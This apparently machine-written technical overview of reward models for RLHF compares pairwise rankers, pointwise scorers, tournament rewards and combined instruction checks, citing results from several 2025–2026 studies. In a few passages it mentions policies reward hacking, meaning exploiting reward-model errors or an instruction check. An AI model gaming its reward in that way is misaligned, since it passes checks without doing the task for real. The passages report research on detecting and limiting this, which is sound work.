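The average score across all eight public tests rose by about 1 point. Part of this gain may come from a more accurate reward model. With a smaller base model, the pairwise version picked the better answer more often than a pointwise one, by 69.5% to 65.8% on ByteDance's own data and 74.4% to 70.9% on outside prompts. The policy experiment changed both the reward model and the form of the reward, so it can't separate their effects.

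The choice of reference also mattered. The researchers sampled answers from the policy before reinforcement learning and used a pointwise reward model to pick the best as the reference. A smaller policy scored 39.2 overall when the reference was a single random answer, 40.7 with the best of 5, and 41.7 with the best of 30. With the best of 50, the score fell to 41.2, probably because the pointwise model had begun to pick answers whose high scores came from its own errors. Even the worst of 5 (40.1) worked better than a random answer. The researchers attribute this to random answers varying in quality, so that a reward of 0.7 means something different from one prompt to the next.

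### Tournaments

A single reference can't separate two answers that both beat it easily. Tournaments compare the new answers with each other but skip most of the pairs. *ArenaRL*, designed for agents that plan trips or write research reports, first has the policy write one answer by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge compares every other answer with this one, and the results determine the seeds for a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. This takes 2(N − 1) comparisons for N answers, so a group of 16 needs 30 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

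The final ranking becomes a reward:

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

The best answer has rank 0. Four answers, from best to worst, get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the same as counting wins gives in the earlier table. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same seeding and formula, then assigns the credit to parts of an agent's work.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) judges each answer as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the whole group. The judge compares it with the best, the median and the worst of the answers already finished. A raw win rate would be misleading because answers face different opponents, so the method converts the comparisons into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

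Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of these conversions in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write long research reports with a search tool, using eight answers per prompt and a 72-billion-parameter judge. They changed only the way of turning judgements into rewards, keeping the judge, the training data and the written criteria for each prompt the same. GDPO is a variant of GRPO for several rewards.

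| Reward | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| One overall score per answer | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on the written criteria, with GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on the written criteria, with GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Four knockouts between pairs | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight tournaments in groups of four | 41.2 | 55.1 |

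With a single overall score, the policy had lost all its gains by the end of the second pass. Comparisons did much better, but so did separate scores with GDPO, which matched the full win rate. This suggests that some of the weakness of pointwise scoring came from how GRPO used the scores.

The tournaments' lead over the win rate is less certain. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, whose scores after two passes ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. The average was 51.8, only about 1 point above the win rate, and four of the ten scored below it. Tournaments also don't always reduce the number of comparisons, since four knockouts among eight answers take 28, as many as comparing every pair. The model that graded the final reports had also judged answers during training, so some of the gains may reflect its biases.

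### Relative rewards from models that read one answer

A developer can compute win rates from an ordinary pointwise model's scores, without a pairwise ranker. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this in image generation by comparing the scores within each group of images and rewarding the resulting win rates. Training directly on the scores had made the policy's images drift towards a dark style, and switching to win rates greatly reduced this. The reward model was unchanged, so the improvement came from converting the scores to win rates. One likely reason is that an image with a wildly inflated score can still win only once against each rival.

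*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* goes further by keeping several relative rewards separate. It uses the General Preference Model and treats each pair of numbers that describes an answer as a separate dimension. For each dimension, training measures how far an answer beats the rest of its group and standardizes the results, so no dimension can dominate just because its numbers are larger. It then adds the standardized results using weights that depend on the prompt.

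With the new method and an 8-billion-parameter reward model with three dimensions, a policy built on Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on the same Skywork data, reached 41.9%. The new method scored 44.2% with only one dimension, so most of its gain came from using three. Standardizing all the dimensions together instead of separately lowered the score by about 4 points.

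The researchers measured the Bradley-Terry run after it had peaked and begun to get worse, which makes the gap look larger. They also list SimPO's result with PairRM's labels (44.7%), although SimPO came much closer to the new method with ArmoRM's labels (53.7%).

Keeping the dimensions apart also lets the training software monitor each one. If a dimension comes to account for more of the differences between answers than it did at the start, the software lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This made little difference in the first pass through the prompts but added almost 9 points by the fifth. The dimensions have no names, however, so a developer can see that one is gaining influence but not whether it stands for length, tone or something else.

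### Changing weights and setting minimums

Named scores, such as ArmoRM's, let a developer serve people with different priorities. Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 3 for complexity, and answer B scores 3.5 and 1. An expert might want weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which give A 3.7 and B 2.75. A beginner who finds technical language hard might want 0.7 and −0.3, which give A 1.9 and B 2.15. In best-of-N, the reward model scores the answers only once, and the service can pick a different winner for each user.

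Training is less flexible because the policy learns from whichever weights the developer used. To serve both users, the developer needs to train either two policies or one that takes the user's priorities as input.

Minimum scores work well at the labelling stage. A developer preparing data for DPO can discard every pair whose chosen answer scores below 3 for correctness, so the policy never learns to imitate well-written answers that the reward model scored as incorrect. Filtering also avoids a problem with cut-offs in PPO, which give all failing answers the same reward. However, it leaves fewer prompts to learn from, and the hardest prompts are probably the most likely to be removed.

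Sahu and Wells use ArmoRM's objectives to test whether a policy still performs well when people's priorities change. Preferences based on one mixture of objectives may not match those of later users. They assume that later preferences lie within a set distance of the training preferences, and they train the policy for the worst case within that distance. They report that this method beat earlier ones, both ordinary and robust, on mixtures that were absent from training. The experiment needs a reward model with separate scores that can be combined in different proportions. But if ArmoRM's helpfulness score is wrong, every mixture that includes it will contain the same error.

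### A preference score behind an instruction check

Objectives can also come from different sources. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues wanted a policy that obeys strict instructions, such as a 300-word limit, and still writes well. A program can check the word limit, but it would also pass a terrible 200-word summary. When they rewarded only passing the check, the policy's Arena-Hard results got worse.

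For their models that always reason before answering, they combined the check with the 72-billion-parameter reward model's score:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Here z is the answer's preference score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose four answers have preference scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the first breaks the word limit. Its reward is 0, even though it has the highest preference score. The others get 1.61, 1.39 and 1.21. Every answer that passes gets more than 1, so good style cannot make up for a broken rule, though it could in a weighted sum.

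| Policy | Reward | IFEval before and after | Arena-Hard before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, always reasons | Check and preference score | 45.5 → 83.3 | 89.9 → 86.3 |
| 14 billion, always reasons | Check and preference score | 56.2 → 81.3 | 93.1 → 90.2 |
| 8 billion, reasoning optional | Check, with reasoning switched off | 50.1 → 90.4 | 90.1 → 88.0 |

The combined reward greatly improved obedience but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 3 points. When trained without a preference score, the policy with optional reasoning improved more in obedience and lost less on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues think a policy is less likely to exploit the check when it answers without reasoning first. The combined rule is a sensible way to enforce a minimum standard, but these results don't show that it is the best way.

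They used a cruder rule for mixed languages. If the policy used another language in reply to an English prompt, they set its reward to 10 below the lowest in the batch. In a group of eight, one such penalty leaves the other seven answers with nearly equal credit, so the policy learns little about which of them were better.

### Small and large models together

A small ranker can judge the easy pairs and a larger model the rest. One simple test of whether a pair is easy is to run the ranker on the two answers in both orders and check that it picks the same winner. By the estimates in the section on cost, two runs of a 0.4-billion-parameter ranker take 1.6 trillion operations, and scoring both answers with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 19.2 trillion. If a quarter of the pairs go to the larger model, the average is 1.6 + 0.25 × 19.2 = 6.4 trillion operations per pair, a third of the average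 if the larger model scored every pair.

The effect on accuracy depends on how well the ranker's confidence predicts whether it is right. Suppose, hypothetically, that the ranker keeps 75% of pairs and passes the rest to the larger model. The ranker is right on 85% of the pairs it keeps and 55% of those it passes on, while the larger model is right on 88% and 75%. The ranker alone would then be right 77.5% of the time, the combination 82.5% and the larger model alone about 85%. In practice, a ranker may keep many pairs it should pass on, since PairRM tends to be confident even about near-identical answers.

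ByteDance's framework already combines two reward models, since a pointwise one picks the reference answers and a pairwise one supplies the rewards.

Another option is distillation, training a small model to copy a larger one's judgements. Skywork's small models learned partly from labels by much larger models and outscored ArmoRM, so distillation can work well for ranking. Copying a pairwise model into a pointwise one seems harder. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* tested a version in which a pointwise model was trained so that the gap between its scores for two answers matched the pairwise model's reward. The pointwise model was then used to train the network that estimates expected rewards in PPO. The resulting policy averaged 39.7 over six skills, against 41.8 when that network could read the reference answer and learned from the pairwise reward directly.

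The researchers blame the distillation, because a model that reads one answer can't reproduce a judgement based on two. The published formula may also have contributed. Two identical answers have a pairwise reward of 0.5, but the gap between their pointwise scores must be 0, so the distilled model can't match its target for such pairs.

A developer can also train a pointwise judge directly from preference pairs. *IRPM* does this with a generative model to avoid the computation that pairwise judges need during reinforcement learning.

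### What recent pipelines use

The reward models in the ByteDance and Nvidia pipelines fit neither of the original designs. ByteDance's is pairwise, but is a generative language model, not a small encoder. Nvidia's is large and takes one answer at a time, but returns a single score. Its training data included HelpSteer2, but Wang and colleagues used only that dataset's preferences, not its ratings of separate qualities.

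They also give each kind of reward its own stage of training. Training starts with the preference model, then moves to instruction checks, verifiable rewards for maths and programming, and finally software repair. The preference model therefore has to judge only what a program can't check, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give good prose relative to correct code.

In their tests of base models, a 14-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen2.5 scored 93.2 on RewardBench. One built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7 with reasoning switched off and 46.4 with it on, which is below chance. The team suspects that Qwen3's training concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general preferences. Starting from a model already trained on 15 million preference pairs helped early in training, but the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size finished slightly ahead.

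Wang and colleagues suggest that a large generative reward model could eventually address the conflict between preferences and strict instructions. The tournament methods already use generative judges that follow written criteria, mostly for long reports and agents' work. Generating these answers is slow enough that a slow judge matters less.

### Which design suits which task

| Situation | Design the evidence favours | Main reason |
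|---|---|---|
| Labelling short answers for DPO with little computing power | Small pairwise ranker | DPO needs only the order, and PairRM's labels produced large gains |
| Labelling answers for DPO with room for an 8-billion-parameter model | Pointwise scorer with well-chosen training data | ArmoRM's labels beat PairRM's with all nine training methods |
| Best-of-N with many answers | Pointwise scorer | It needs one run per answer |
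| Long PPO or GRPO runs on open-ended prompts | Large single-score model, tested with the policy it will train | Larger models resisted reward hacking better in Nvidia's tests |
| Long reports or agents' work | Large generative judge, with comparisons or separately handled criteria | Both worked better than one overall score per answer |
| Users with different priorities, or a need to monitor particular qualities | Multi-objective scorer | Developers can inspect and reweight its scores |
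| Instructions that a program can check | Program check, with a preference score for answers that pass | Good style can't make up for a broken rule |
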